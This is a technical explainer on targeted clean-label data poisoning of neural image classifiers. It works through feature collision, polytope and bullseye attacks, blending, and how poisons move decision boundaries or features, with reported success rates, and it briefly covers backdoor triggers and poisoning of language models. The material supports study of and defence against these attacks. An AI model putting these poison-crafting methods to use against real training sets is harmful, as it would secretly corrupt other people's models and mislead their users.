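# How data poisoning makes neural networks misclassify, layer by layer

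## Poisoned training data, layers and decision boundaries

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters or adds training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them makes errors the attacker chose. The earliest case that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists is a 2006 attack on software that writes signatures for computer worms. Later attacks targeted spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers. In one form that leaves almost no outward sign, a few altered training images make a neural network mislabel a single unaltered test image while barely changing its other answers.

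Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used doctored photographs of frogs to make a network label an airplane as a frog. In such an attack, the airplane is the target, airplane is its true class, and frog is the poison class. The base images are the clean frog photographs the attacker starts with, and the poisons are the altered versions that go into the training set. The model trained on that set is the victim model. Shafahi and colleagues use "target class" to mean the target's true class, while NIST uses it to mean the class the attacker wants the network to output.

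### Kinds of attack

An indiscriminate attack, which NIST calls an availability attack, lowers a network's overall accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues cite a result in which changes to 3% of the training set reduced test accuracy by 11%. A system's owner can notice such a loss through ordinary monitoring. A targeted attack changes the answer for only one or a few inputs, so monitoring does not help much. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) trained 72 networks at each of three levels of poisoning (none, 0.5% and 5% of the training set), and accuracy on held-out images settled at about 80% at all three.

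In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, such as a small patch, to some training images, and the network learns to associate the pattern with a label the attacker chose. The network then assigns that label to any test image that carries the pattern, which is called the backdoor trigger. The attacker therefore also has to alter the test input, which a targeted attack like the airplane-and-frog example does not require.

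Attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. An attacker who does can simply add the airplane itself to the training set, labelled "frog". Deep networks can fit arbitrary labels, so training will usually make the network memorise the wrong one. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the obvious baseline, and NIST gives it as the reason most research on targeted attacks assumes that the attacker has no control over labels. Without that control, the attacker is left with a clean-label attack, in which a person looking at each poisoned image would agree with its label. A doctored frog still looks like a frog, so checking the labels doesn't catch it.

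The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker may alter. Experiments often use 1%, which is 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An outsider may not be able to alter that large a share of a real dataset. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites an estimate that someone buying expired web domains could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of roughly 400 million images with captions. That is about 40,000 images, but only a hundredth of the share commonly used in experiments.

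### Layers, scores and the boundary

A deep classifier is a stack of layers, h_1 to h_L, with a linear map on top. The first layer takes the pixels of an image x. Each later layer forms weighted sums of the outputs of the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The output of layer l for input x is h_l(x). The last hidden layer, h_L, is called the penultimate layer because only the final classifier comes after it, and its outputs are the features of the image. The network in the frog experiments had 192 features. InceptionV3, a larger network that Shafahi and colleagues also attacked, has 2,048.

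The final classifier holds one weight vector w_c and one constant b_c for each class c, and computes a score:

s_c(x) = w_c·h_L(x) + b_c

The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Airplane (a) and frog (f) tie where

(w_a − w_f)·h_L(x) + (b_a − b_f) = 0

and this is the decision boundary between them. Seen as a condition on the features, it is a single linear equation, so the boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to w_a − w_f. (With ten classes, only the part where these two outscore the other eight separates their regions.) Seen as a condition on the pixels, the same equation has all the nonlinear layers inside it. The set of images that satisfy it bends, and may fall into several pieces.

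A small change to the pixels can therefore move an image far in feature space. Clean-label poisoning depends on this. An attacker can search for an image that still looks like a frog to a person but has nearly the same features as the target. This technique is called feature collision.

How safely the network gets an image right is its margin:

m(x) = s_true(x) − the highest score of any other class

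The margin is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. Doubling every weight and constant in the final classifier doubles the margin but leaves the boundary where it was, so the margin is not a distance. The distance from the features of an airplane to the frog boundary is s_a − s_f divided by the length of w_a − w_f. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the target receives the label the attacker chose, so a negative margin on the target is not always a success. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed by this definition.

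### How one training example moves another image's score

Training turns the scores into probabilities, P_c(x) = exp(s_c(x)) divided by the sum of exp(s_k(x)) over all classes k. The usual loss for an example is −log of the probability of its label. Training then lowers the loss by small steps against its gradient. For a poison z with the label "frog" and a step size η, the step in the final classifier is

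w_f ← w_f + η(1 − P_f(z)) h_L(z), and w_a ← w_a − η P_a(z) h_L(z)

with matching changes to the constants. Now take the target t, which is nowhere in the training set. If the layers below stay fixed, its lead for airplane over frog, s_a(t) − s_f(t), changes by

−η (1 − P_f(z) + P_a(z)) (h_L(z)·h_L(t) + 1)

The size of the effect depends on how wrong the network currently is about the poison and how closely the poison's features align with the target's.

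For example, suppose there are two classes, two features and no constants, with w_a = (1, 0) and w_f = (0, 1). The target has features (3, 1), so its scores are 3 and 1 and its margin is 2. A poison labelled "frog" has the same features, and the network gives it a probability of 0.88 of being an airplane. One training step on the poison with η = 0.1 reduces the target's margin to 0.24. A second step reduces it to −0.88, and the network now classifies the airplane as a frog. A first step on an ordinary frog with features (0, 2) would have reduced the margin by only 0.05, because the network already labels that frog correctly and its features have little in common with the target's. In real training, the clean airplanes push the margin back up at every pass through the data, so the outcome depends on the balance between them and the poisons.

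When the lower layers train too, the same reasoning applies to all the weights at once. To a first approximation, a step on z changes the target's loss for the label "frog" by −η times the dot product of two gradients, one for the poison and one for the target with the false label. Geiping and colleagues built their attack on this relation. If the two gradients point the same way, a step on the poison has part of the effect of a step on the mislabelled target.

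Targets differ greatly in how far they must be pushed before a network misclassifies them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, propose a way to measure this without running an attack. They take one gradient step on the target with the false label and find the smallest step size at which the clean network predicts that label. They also ran 900 attacks, on 100 airplanes from CIFAR-10 with each of the nine other classes as the poison class, and trained eight networks for each attack. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked every time and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of the runs. Images that clean networks had classified correctly and steadily throughout training were harder to attack, with success rates as low as 47% for some classes, against 94% for images on which the networks had wavered. An average success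 rate therefore depends heavily on which targets the experimenter drew, and this affects most of the older figures in the field.

### The attacker's two-level problem

The attacker does not set the weights. The victim does, by training, and the attacker can only choose the data. Let D be the clean training data, P the poisons, t the target and θ all the weights of the network. The problem then has two levels:

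Outer level: choose P to minimise the loss of t with the label "frog", measured at the weights θ(P).

Inner level: θ(P) are the weights that minimise the training loss on D and P together.

A clean-label attack adds the condition that each poison stays close to its base image and keeps that image's label. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an indiscriminate attack as one in which the outer level of the optimisation instead maximises the loss on held-out data.

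To improve the poisons by gradient descent, the attacker must know how changing a pixel of a poison would change the trained weights. If the training loss has a single smooth minimum, this can be calculated using the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives for every pair of weights. For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries. A more serious problem is that a deep network's loss has more than one minimum, and the one training reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the examples, neither of which the attacker knows. Influence functions, which use the inverse Hessian to estimate the effect of a training example, become unreliable in deep networks for related reasons, according to earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite.

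An attacker could also differentiate through the whole training run, but Huang and colleagues put its length at about 100,000 steps in their setting, and numerical error grows along the way. They look ahead two steps instead. Other attacks treat the features as fixed or match gradients. Every practical attack on a deep network solves an easier problem than the real one, so an attack may fail because the approximation is poor, and its failure is little evidence of how robust the network is.

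Finding the fewest label changes an attacker needs is hard even for a classifier with no hidden layers. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study a classifier that outputs the sign of w·x + b and an attacker who can only change training labels. They look for the smallest number of changes after which some linear classifier fits all the labels and also gives a chosen test point the label the attacker wants. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Their approximate tool found a handwritten 0 that such a classifier could read as a 4 after two label changes among thousands of examples, although ordinary training might not produce that classifier. The difficulty of the exact problem does not prevent attacks, because an attacker does not need the smallest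 set of changes.

### Which weights the victim trains

A poison's possible effects inside the network depend on which layers the victim trains. In last-layer retraining, which is common where data are scarce, the victim takes a pretrained network, freezes h_1 to h_L, and fits only the final classifier to the new data. The poisons therefore cannot change the target's features. In end-to-end fine-tuning, the victim also starts from pretrained weights but trains every layer, so both the features and the boundary can change. Training from scratch starts every layer at random weights, so there are no useful features at the outset for a poison to collide with. The attacker has to prepare the poisons on stand-in networks and hope that the effect carries over to the victim's network.

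The papers do not use these names consistently. Shafahi and colleagues use "transfer learning" to mean retraining only the last layer and "end-to-end training" to mean fine-tuning from pretrained weights, while Huang and colleagues write of "end-to-end training from scratch". The regime matters because poisons made for one can be useless in another. When Huang and colleagues put feature-collision poisons into the training data of networks that started from random weights, the success rate was zero at every budget they tried.

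### Does the boundary move, or the target?

Shafahi and colleagues project the 192 features onto a plane so that they can be plotted, and Huang and colleagues use the same projection. The first axis, u, runs along the line joining two centroids, the average features of the airplanes, μ_a, and of the frogs, μ_f. The second axis, v, comes from the weight vector perpendicular to the boundary, d = w_a − w_f. Subtracting the part of d that lies along u and scaling the remainder to length one gives v. Each image x has the coordinates (h_L(x)·u, h_L(x)·v) on the plane.

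Because d lies in the plane of u and v, the plot shows the boundary as an exact straight line, with every image on the correct side and at the correct distance from it. The plot is therefore good evidence of which of the two classes scores higher for each image. It is much weaker evidence that two images have the same features, because images that coincide in the plane can be far apart in the other 190 directions.

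With this picture in mind, there are two ways for a target to end up on the wrong side. The line can move across the target, or the target can move across the line. Let h be the target's features in the clean network and β = b_a − b_f, and mark the values after poisoning with a dash. The lead of airplane over frog changes by the sum of three terms:

- (d′ − d)·h + (β′ − β), the part due to the boundary
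- d·(h′ − h), the part due to the features
- (d′ − d)·(h′ − h), which is zero unless both have changed

In last-layer retraining, only the first term can differ from zero. Shafahi and colleagues found that the boundary turned by 23 degrees on average in that regime. When they fine-tuned all layers, it turned by only fractions of a degree, and the target's features moved into the poison class's region of feature space instead. They concluded that the two regimes have fundamentally different mechanisms. But the two experiments also used different networks, images and numbers of poisons, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the regime.

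For networks trained from scratch, h′ − h can be a difference between unrelated numbers, because two networks with different random starting weights can hold the same features in a different order and still give identical answers. We can still compare where the target lies in each network relative to that network's representations of clean airplanes and frogs.

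## How retraining only the last layer turns the decision boundary

In last-layer retraining only the boundary can move, so the attacker needs clean-label poisons that bring it across one fixed point in feature space.

### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues define a poison p as the image x that minimises

||f(x) − f(t)||² + β||x − b||²

Here f(x) denotes the penultimate-layer features h_L(x), t is the target and b is the base image. The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the target in feature space. The second is the squared pixel distance between the poison and the base image, which keeps the two looking alike. The number β (unrelated to the earlier β, which was a difference of constants) sets the balance between the two terms. A small β gives a closer collision but a more visible alteration. The search starts from the base image and alternates between moving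 the poison's features closer to the target's and moving its pixels part of the way back to the base image.

The search can succeed because an image has many more pixel values than the penultimate layer has features. Many different images therefore have nearly the same features, and some of them look like the base image. The attacker needs a copy of the victim's pretrained network, since f is that network. Shafahi and colleagues stopped a search early once the poison and the target were less than 3 units apart in feature space, which was the smallest distance between any two of their training images.

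A classifier trained on clean data would give such a poison the target's true class, because their features nearly coincide. But the poison carries the label of the poison class, so its loss is high, and training moves the boundary until the poison is on the side its label demands. The target is not in the training set, so no term in the loss holds it in place. To see when it changes sides too, let g(z) = w·z + c be the lead of the poison class over the true class after training, for an input with features z. Then

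g(f(t)) = g(f(p)) + w·(f(t) − f(p)) ≥ g(f(p)) − ||w|| ||f(t) − f(p)||

Dividing each lead by ||w|| gives a distance from the boundary. The target is certain to change sides if it is closer to the poison than the poison is to the boundary.

### A boundary that turns by 45 degrees

Suppose there are two features and one clean training example per class, at (−2, 0) for the true class and (2, 0) for the poison class. The victim fits a maximum-margin classifier (a linear support vector machine), which chooses the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Its score is positive for the poison class and negative for the true class, and is scaled so that examples at the edges of the gap score +1 and −1.

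On the clean data, the boundary is the vertical line x = 0 and the score is x/2. A target at (−1, 1.2) scores −0.5 and gets its true class. The attacker adds a poison with features (−1, 1), 0.2 away from the target. The clean classifier also scores the poison −0.5, which is the wrong sign for its label.

When the victim retrains, the closest pair of opposing examples is (−2, 0) and (−1, 1). The widest gap lies between them, and the new boundary runs halfway across it, along the line x + y + 1 = 0. The new score, x + y + 1, is −1 for the true-class example, +1 for the poison and +3 for the clean poison-class example. The weight vector has changed from (1/2, 0) to (1, 1), so the boundary has turned by 45 degrees. The target now scores −1 + 1.2 + 1 = 1.2, so the classifier assigns it to the poison class.

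This result is consistent with the distance condition, since the poison is 0.71 from the new boundary and only 0.2 from the target. Every training example has the right label, so the victim's training accuracy is perfect. The only sign of the poison in the fit is that the gap between the classes narrows from 4 to about 1.41.

### One poison among 1,801 images

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3. They froze all but the final layer, which they retrained to tell dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They targeted 1,099 test images (698 dogs and 401 fish) one at a time. For each target, they added one poison image to the training set and retrained the final layer from random weights. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. Test accuracy was 99.5% without poison and fell by an average of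 0.2 percentage points with it, and by 0.4 at most.

Shafahi and colleagues report that an earlier attack on the same network and task, from Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), succeeded 57% of the time. Koh and Liang estimated each training image's influence and used the estimate to alter the image in the direction that would most increase the target's loss, changing each pixel by at most 2 steps out of 255. Feature collision still succeeded every time under that limit, so larger alterations do not explain its advantage.

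The training set has 1,801 images, fewer than the 2,048 entries in the weight vector that separates dogs from fish. Requiring an exact score for each image gives 1,801 linear equations, which have a solution for any labels if the feature vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The classifier can then fit the poison and still label every other training image correctly. Shafahi and colleagues assume only that no image appears twice, which is slightly too weak because no linear classifier can correctly label three different points on a line as dog, fish, dog in that order. In practice, the training loss came close to zero and the classifier labelled every training image correctly, including the poison.

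They also added 900 cat images, which brought the training set to 2,701, and all 100 attacks succeeded again. With more images than features, a linear classifier can't fit every possible labelling of the training set, so counting equations no longer guarantees a fit. This set was easy enough to fit anyway. Having more weights than examples makes the poison more likely to succeed, but it isn't required.

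In this dog-and-fish experiment, the decision boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees, mostly during the first pass through the training data. The poison may not account for all of this rotation. When there are more weights than examples, the data do not fully determine the weight vector, so two classifiers trained on identical clean data, starting from different random weights, can also differ by some angle. How much of the rotation the poison caused depends on the size of that angle.

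The boundary can rotate a lot without doing much harm to other predictions. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a backdoor attack with a single poison, whose label the attacker chooses. If every clean example has a component of zero along the poison's direction, the classifier can fit the poison by adding weight in that direction alone, which leaves its scores on clean data unchanged. The theorem guarantees that the attack succeeds if such a poison is longer than 1/√C, where C is the weight of training errors relative to the penalty on large weights. If the clean examples do have components along the poison, the length that guarantees success grows with the number of examples. The attacker has less freedom with a collision poison, because its features have to match those of the target, which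 resemble those of other images in the true class. The small loss of accuracy on dogs and fish suggests that 2,048 features still left enough room to rotate the boundary without changing many other predictions.

### When no poison is close to the target

If the poison is again at (−1, 1) but the target is at (−1.6, 0.2), the target scores −1.6 + 0.2 + 1 = −0.4 and keeps its true class. The target is one unit from the poison and less than half a unit from the clean true-class example at (−2, 0).

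A second poison at (−2.2, −0.6) is also one unit from the target, in the opposite direction, so the target lies midway between the two poisons. Adding it changes the maximum-margin score to 8x − 6y + 15, which is −1 for the true-class example and +1 for each poison. The target now scores −12.8 − 1.2 + 15 = +1, so its class has changed, even though the second poison is no closer to it than the first and the true-class example is still its nearest neighbour.

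A poison can also fail even when it is the target's nearest neighbour. If two true-class examples are at (−3, −1) and (3, −1) and a poison is at (0, 1), with the rest of the poison class further up, the boundary is the horizontal axis and the score is y. A target at (0, −0.5) is 1.5 from the poison and more than 3 from either true-class example, but its score is −0.5, so it keeps its class.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, draw a similar case and then work out which arrangements of poisons are certain to succeed. The answer uses convex combinations, which are weighted averages whose weights are zero or more and add up to one. All the convex combinations of a set of points form its convex polytope: a line segment for two points, a filled triangle for three points that are not on one line. Write h_t for the target's features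 and p_1 to p_k for those of the poisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that two statements are equivalent:

- Every linear classifier that gives all the poisons the poison class also gives it to the target.
- The target's features are a convex combination of the poisons' features, h_t = c_1 p_1 + … + c_k p_k.

Any linear classifier that assigns all the poisons to the poison class also assigns the target to that class. For each rival class, the poison class's score minus the rival's is a function w·z + c, which is positive at every poison. Because the weights in the combination add up to one, the function's value at h_t is the same weighted average of its values at the poisons, so it is positive there too.

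For the other direction, suppose that h_t lies outside the polytope. We can then build a classifier that separates it from the poisons. Let u be the point of the polytope closest to h_t, and define

q(z) = (u − h_t)·(z − u)

At the target, q equals −||u − h_t||², which is negative. If we move from u a small fraction η of the way towards any poison p_j, we stay inside the polytope, so we cannot get closer to h_t than u is. The derivative of ½||u + η(p_j − u) − h_t||² at η = 0 must therefore be at least zero. This derivative is (u − h_t)·(p_j − u) = q(p_j), so q is at least zero at every poison. (The published proof states that the derivative is zero, but the argument needs only that it is not negative.) Adding the constant ½||u − h_t||² to q makes it strictly positive at every poison and leaves it negative at the target. We use the result as the score of the poison class and give every other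 class a score of zero. This classifier assigns every poison to the poison class and the target to some other class, so the first statement fails whenever the second one does.

With a single poison, the polytope is one point, so the condition requires an exact feature collision. The condition is this strict because its guarantee covers every classifier. A real victim trains only one, so a target outside the polytope may still change class, as the target at (−1, 1.2) did.

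The guarantee also assumes that the victim's classifier fits the poisons. In the two-poison example, fitting them required a narrow gap of 0.2 and a weight vector of length 10, compared with 0.5 on the clean data. If the victim penalises large weights or stops training early, the classifier might misclassify one of the poisons.

### Centring the target

The polytope is useful when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network. A poison whose features match the target's in one network usually won't match them in another. Zhu and colleagues therefore prepare a handful of poisons on many stand-in networks. For each network, they minimise the distance between the target's features and some convex combination of the poisons' features, and the combination's weights may differ between networks. In a new network, the target only has to lie close enough to the polytope. It will almost never lie exactly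 inside, because five poisons in a space with hundreds of dimensions span a figure with no volume, but more points are close to a polytope than to any one of its corners.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found a weakness in this objective. The distance falls to zero as soon as the target enters the polytope, and nothing then draws it further in. It tends to end up near the edge, where a small difference between networks can put it outside. Their remedy is to fix all the weights at 1/k, so that the poisons' average features have to match the target's:

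minimise ||f(t) − (1/k)(f(p_1) + … + f(p_k))||²

in each stand-in network, after dividing by the squared length of f(t). The pair of poisons around (−1.6, 0.2) has this arrangement. Zhu and colleagues described equal weights as a return to feature collision, but a collision requires each poison to match the target, while here only the average has to.

Equal weights also make the attack less dependent on any single poison. When the target's features exactly equal the average of the poisons' features, the target's lead for the poison class over the true class is the average of the poisons' leads, because the last layer is linear. One poison that the victim fails to fit then does limited damage to the attack, whereas the attack can fail if a poison carrying most of the weight is not fitted.

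Aghakhani and colleagues checked whether the gain came from equal weights or just from fixing them in advance. They ran nine versions with other fixed weights, and those with more even weights generally succeeded more often, especially on network designs that were not among the stand-ins. They measured evenness by entropy, which peaks at 2.32 bits for five equal weights. The weights in the original polytope attack had an average entropy of about 1.70 bits.

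They also found that attacks failed mainly because clean images of the true class lay close to the target in the victim's feature space. With five poisons, the retrained classifier labelled only 84% of the poisons as their own class, so the condition for the guarantee often did not hold. Going from three poisons to five and then ten raised the success rate from 28% to 42.5% and then 57.75%. The extra poisons generally did not bring the poisons' average closer to the target, but they outnumbered the true-class images nearby. Beyond a certain point, larger pixel changes made little difference because those true-class images were still there. Zhao and colleagues note that the effect of feature collision gradually wears off if the victim keeps retraining on new clean data.

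### Networks the attacker has not seen

Zhu and colleagues tested how well poisons transfer from 18 stand-in networks of six designs to eight victim networks. Six victims shared those designs but had different random weights, and the other two had designs that the attacker had not used. Each victim retrained its last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images, five of which were poisoned ships, and the targets were 50 frogs. Feature collision succeeded no more than half the time against any victim. The polytope attack, with its condition applied only to the penultimate layer, succeeded about 50% of the time or more against most of them. In the same setting, the stronger versions of Aghakhani and colleagues' attack raised the success rate by 7 to 8 percentage points over the polytope attack. When the stand-ins and the victim shared no training images, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time, and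 centring brought almost no gain.

These tests favoured the attacker. Zhu and colleagues pretrained the networks on other images of the same ten classes and chose training settings that made the victim overfit its 500 images. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) repeated the polytope attack in a similar setup, with a network known to the attacker, and measured 88% success. Success fell to 19% when the victim randomly flipped and cropped its training images, as is standard practice. A flipped or cropped poison no longer has the features the attacker computed.

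Schwarzschild and colleagues then compared the attacks under the same conditions. They pretrained networks on one set of classes, froze them, and trained a new final layer on other classes. They chose targets and poison classes at random, limited pixel changes to 8 steps out of 255, and ran 100 trials per setting. The attacker prepared the poisons on one network, and the victim used either that network or one the attacker had not seen. One of the datasets, TinyImageNet, contains small photographs in 200 classes.

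| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, unseen networks | TinyImageNet, known network | TinyImageNet, unseen networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

Feature collision succeeds 100% of the time on dogs and fish but only 22% of the time on CIFAR-10, although the attacker knows the network in both cases. One likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 victims trained on more images than the classifier could fit. They used 2,500 images, 25 of them poisons, and the known network, a ResNet-18, has only 512 features. Such a classifier may have to misclassify some images, and the poisons are likely to be among them because they sit among images of another class. Image size may also matter, since small images give the attacker fewer pixels to alter. Shafahi and colleagues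 had noticed that higher-resolution base images needed fewer steps to produce a collision. The benchmark does not separate these possible causes.

Centring the target helps the attack a lot when the attacker knows the network. *SAGE* reports more recent results for transfer learning on CIFAR-10 with a known pretrained network, a 1% poison budget and 20 trials per setting. Undefended networks assigned the target to the poison class in 95–100% of the bullseye attacks and 15–35% of the feature-collision attacks.

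Most of that advantage disappears against unseen networks, where the success rates in the table stay at or below 10.5%. Zhu and Aghakhani reported higher rates, which came from using 18 stand-in networks instead of one and a pixel limit about three times as large. An attacker with a single network can place the target precisely among the poisons in that network's feature space, but that arrangement rarely holds in another network.

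## How retraining every layer moves the target's features

A feature collision holds only for one particular set of lower-layer weights. End-to-end fine-tuning changes those weights, so the network can fit a poison by moving the poison's features instead of the decision boundary.

### Why a single poison fails

Shafahi and colleagues tried this on a scaled-down AlexNet, an early design for image recognition. Their version had two convolutional layers, fully connected layers of 384 and 192 units, and a final classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They trained it until it labelled every training image correctly, but its test accuracy was only 74.5%. Then they added one poison image and trained all the layers for ten more passes through the data. The target was an airplane, and the poison was a frog whose penultimate-layer features nearly matched the airplane's.

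The attack failed. After fine-tuning, the poison's features were back among the frogs', the airplane's features were still among the other airplanes', and the boundary had hardly moved. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the network's early feature detectors, which respond too strongly to a faint alteration of the pixels. The poison's features resemble the airplane's only because of this response. Since the poison is labeled "frog", the response causes a training error, and training corrects the detectors.

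A small example shows why the correction costs so little. Suppose that an image has three measurements: the amount of wing shape, the amount of frog texture, and the strength of a faint pattern that people overlook. Two detectors compute

airplane feature = wing + 20 × pattern

frog feature = texture − 10 × pattern

and the network chooses the class with the larger feature. An airplane measuring (3, 0.5, 0) has features (3, 0.5). A frog measuring (0, 2, 0) has features (0, 2), but adding 0.15 of the pattern changes them to (3, 0.5), an exact collision with the airplane. If the detectors are frozen, every final classifier must give the two images the same label. If the detectors can change, setting both pattern weights to zero returns the poison to (0, 2) and leaves the airplane at (3, 0.5). Clean images without the pattern keep their features as well, so nothing in the clean data opposes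 the change.

Gradient descent may not find exactly that solution, but it does tend to change the poison's scores more than the target's. The dot product of gradients that governs how a step on one image affects another splits into one term per layer. In a fully connected network, a step of size η on a poison z changes the target's loss for the label "frog" by roughly −η times

Σ_l (δ_l(z)·δ_l(t)) (h_{l−1}(z)·h_{l−1}(t) + 1)

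Here h_0 is the image, δ_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weighted sums in layer l, and the sum includes the final classifier. Convolutional layers add a sum over positions in the image. A collision in the penultimate layer makes the final classifier's term as large for the target as for the poison. In lower layers, the poison's effect on its own loss depends on the squared length of its activations, while its effect on the target depends on how well the two images' activations align. Those activations can differ a lot in layers the attacker did not match. When they do, the poison's loss falls faster than the target's, and once the poison's loss is low, little gradient remains to move the target.

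### Blending the target into fifty poisons

To keep the poison and the target together during training, Shafahi and colleagues blended the target into the base image before searching for a collision:

b ← γt + (1 − γ)b

With γ = 0.3, each poison is a frog image with the airplane faintly overlaid. The attack also used about 50 poisons per target, each made from a different base image.

Blending works on the first layer in a way that retraining cannot easily undo. For a detector with weights w and constant c, the response to the blended image, before the nonlinear function, is

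γ(w·t + c) + (1 − γ)(w·b + c)

This holds for any w and c, so no matter how training changes the first layer, the layer's response to the poison still includes 30% of its response to the target. But training can remove the effect of the further pixel changes added by the search for a collision.

Varied base images make the target the main thing the poisons share. As a rough illustration, suppose that each poison is 30% target and 70% base image, that all images have length one, and that the base images, apart from what all frogs have in common, point in unrelated directions. Adding up 50 poisons gives 50 × 0.3 = 15 units in the direction of the target. Their individual base parts partly cancel and add up to only about 0.7 × √50, or 5 units. If all 50 poisons came from one frog, its part would add up to 35 units, and the network could fit them by recognising that frog. Shafahi and colleagues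 similarly argue that a network of moderate size cannot find features that separate the target from so many different base images, so training moves the target's features along with those of the poisons.

When Shafahi and colleagues used poisoned dog images to change how the network labeled a bird, 50 poisons succeeded about 60% of the time. The success rate rose with the number of poisons, which they varied from 1 to 70, and fell when they reduced the overlay to 20%. Each rate comes from 30 random targets, so a measured 60% is compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 75%.

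They also attacked outliers, choosing the 50 airplanes that the clean network labelled correctly but with the lowest confidence. With 50 poison frogs per target, 70% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 53% for random airplanes. They reason that an outlier lies far from the other images of its class, so the network can change its label without affecting many of them. The evidence that outliers are easier to attack is modest. If the 53% also comes from 30 trials, a gap this large would appear about 13% of the time even if they were not.

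Final confidence may also be a poor guide to which images are easy targets. Xu and colleagues, who found steadily classified images harder to attack, used gradient matching on networks trained from scratch to target two groups of airplane images with high final confidence. The attack succeeded 47% of the time against the steadier group, whose average confidence was 99.85%, and about 90% of the time against the less steady group, whose average was 99.99%. This does not contradict the result for outliers, because Xu and colleagues used a different attack and excluded low-confidence images from the less steady group. But low confidence may have helped Shafahi and colleagues mainly by picking out images that the network had classified less steadily.

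To find out which parts of the method mattered, Shafahi and colleagues removed them one at a time, still using 50 poisons:

- With all 50 poisons made from one base image, the attack failed. Repeated training on variants of one image makes the network robust to that kind of alteration.
- With blended and varied base images but no search for a feature collision, it failed.
- With varied base images and a collision but no blending, it failed.

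The full method succeeded, mostly during the first pass through the data. It may have worked quickly partly because the network already fitted the clean images perfectly, so the poisons supplied most of the gradient at the start. The comparison shows that all three parts were necessary for one airplane, to which the clean network gave a probability of roughly 70%. It does not include success rates for the reduced methods, and one of them might work on an easier target. Huang and colleagues also report that the collision attack fails without blending under the same fine-tuning conditions.

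Blending weakens the claim that these poisons are clean-label, because it brings the attack closer to inserting the target under a false label. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their frogs with an airplane overlay do not always look clean, though they found the dogs with a bird overlay more convincing. The method penalises pixel changes but sets no firm limit on them. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat photograph that was poisoned under such a penalty and is no longer recognisable as a cat.

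The attack also worked when Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the 2018 all-layer experiment, but its success depended heavily on how the victim trained. With 50 poisons on the small AlexNet, it succeeded in 92% of 100 trials. This rate might be higher than the original because they fine-tuned for 20 passes instead of ten or because they drew the classes at random. The rate fell to 51% when the victim randomly flipped and cropped its training images. Networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent were also harder to poison than those trained with Adam, the optimiser in the original experiments, which adapts the step size for each weight.

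### The target crosses an almost fixed boundary

Even when an attack with 50 poisons succeeded, the final layer's decision boundary turned by only fractions of a degree. Shafahi and colleagues' plots show the target's features crossing that boundary.

If the boundary turns by φ radians and the constants stay the same, its distance from a target with features h changes by at most φ||h||. For a rotation of half a degree (0.0087 radians), that is less than 1% of the length of the feature vector, so only a target that close to the boundary could change sides through the rotation alone. The measured angle does not include changes in the constants, which can shift the boundary without turning it, but the plots show that the target itself moved.

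The training procedure may explain some of the contrast with the 23-degree rotation in last-layer retraining. In that experiment, the final classifier started from random weights and its learning rate was about 540 times as high. In the all-layer experiment, it started from trained weights and took small steps, which would have kept it near its starting point with or without poisons. Comparing layers within the fine-tuned network is more informative, because the lower layers also took small steps, yet together they moved the target across the boundary. They also had far more parameters to adjust. The final classifier has 1,930, while the layers below it have more than 180,000 even without the largest, the first fully connected layer.

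The experiment is good evidence that the target's penultimate features moved, but much weaker evidence about which layers moved them. Shafahi and colleagues write that the network modifies the feature detectors in its shallow layers, but they inferred this from the penultimate features, which depend on every layer below, and did not measure the change layer by layer. Retraining only the layer just before the final classifier could have had the same effect, with both convolutional layers unchanged. That layer turns 384 inputs into 192 features, so two images can have the same 192 features while their 384 inputs differ, and new weights could then separate the poison from the target.

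*Layer of Truth* (2025) examines a different kind of poisoning, in which language models are trained further on poisoned text. It tracks, layer by layer, how far their internal states favour a false statement over a true one. When all of the relevant text was poisoned, the shift was slight in the first 12 layers and by far the largest in the last ones, up to layer 36. This weakens the assumption that poisoning mainly alters shallow layers, but it does not settle the matter for the small AlexNet. A small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones, so the layer with the largest effect may not be where the weights changed. Comparing the target's activations in the AlexNet before and after training, one layer at a time, would answer the question more directly.

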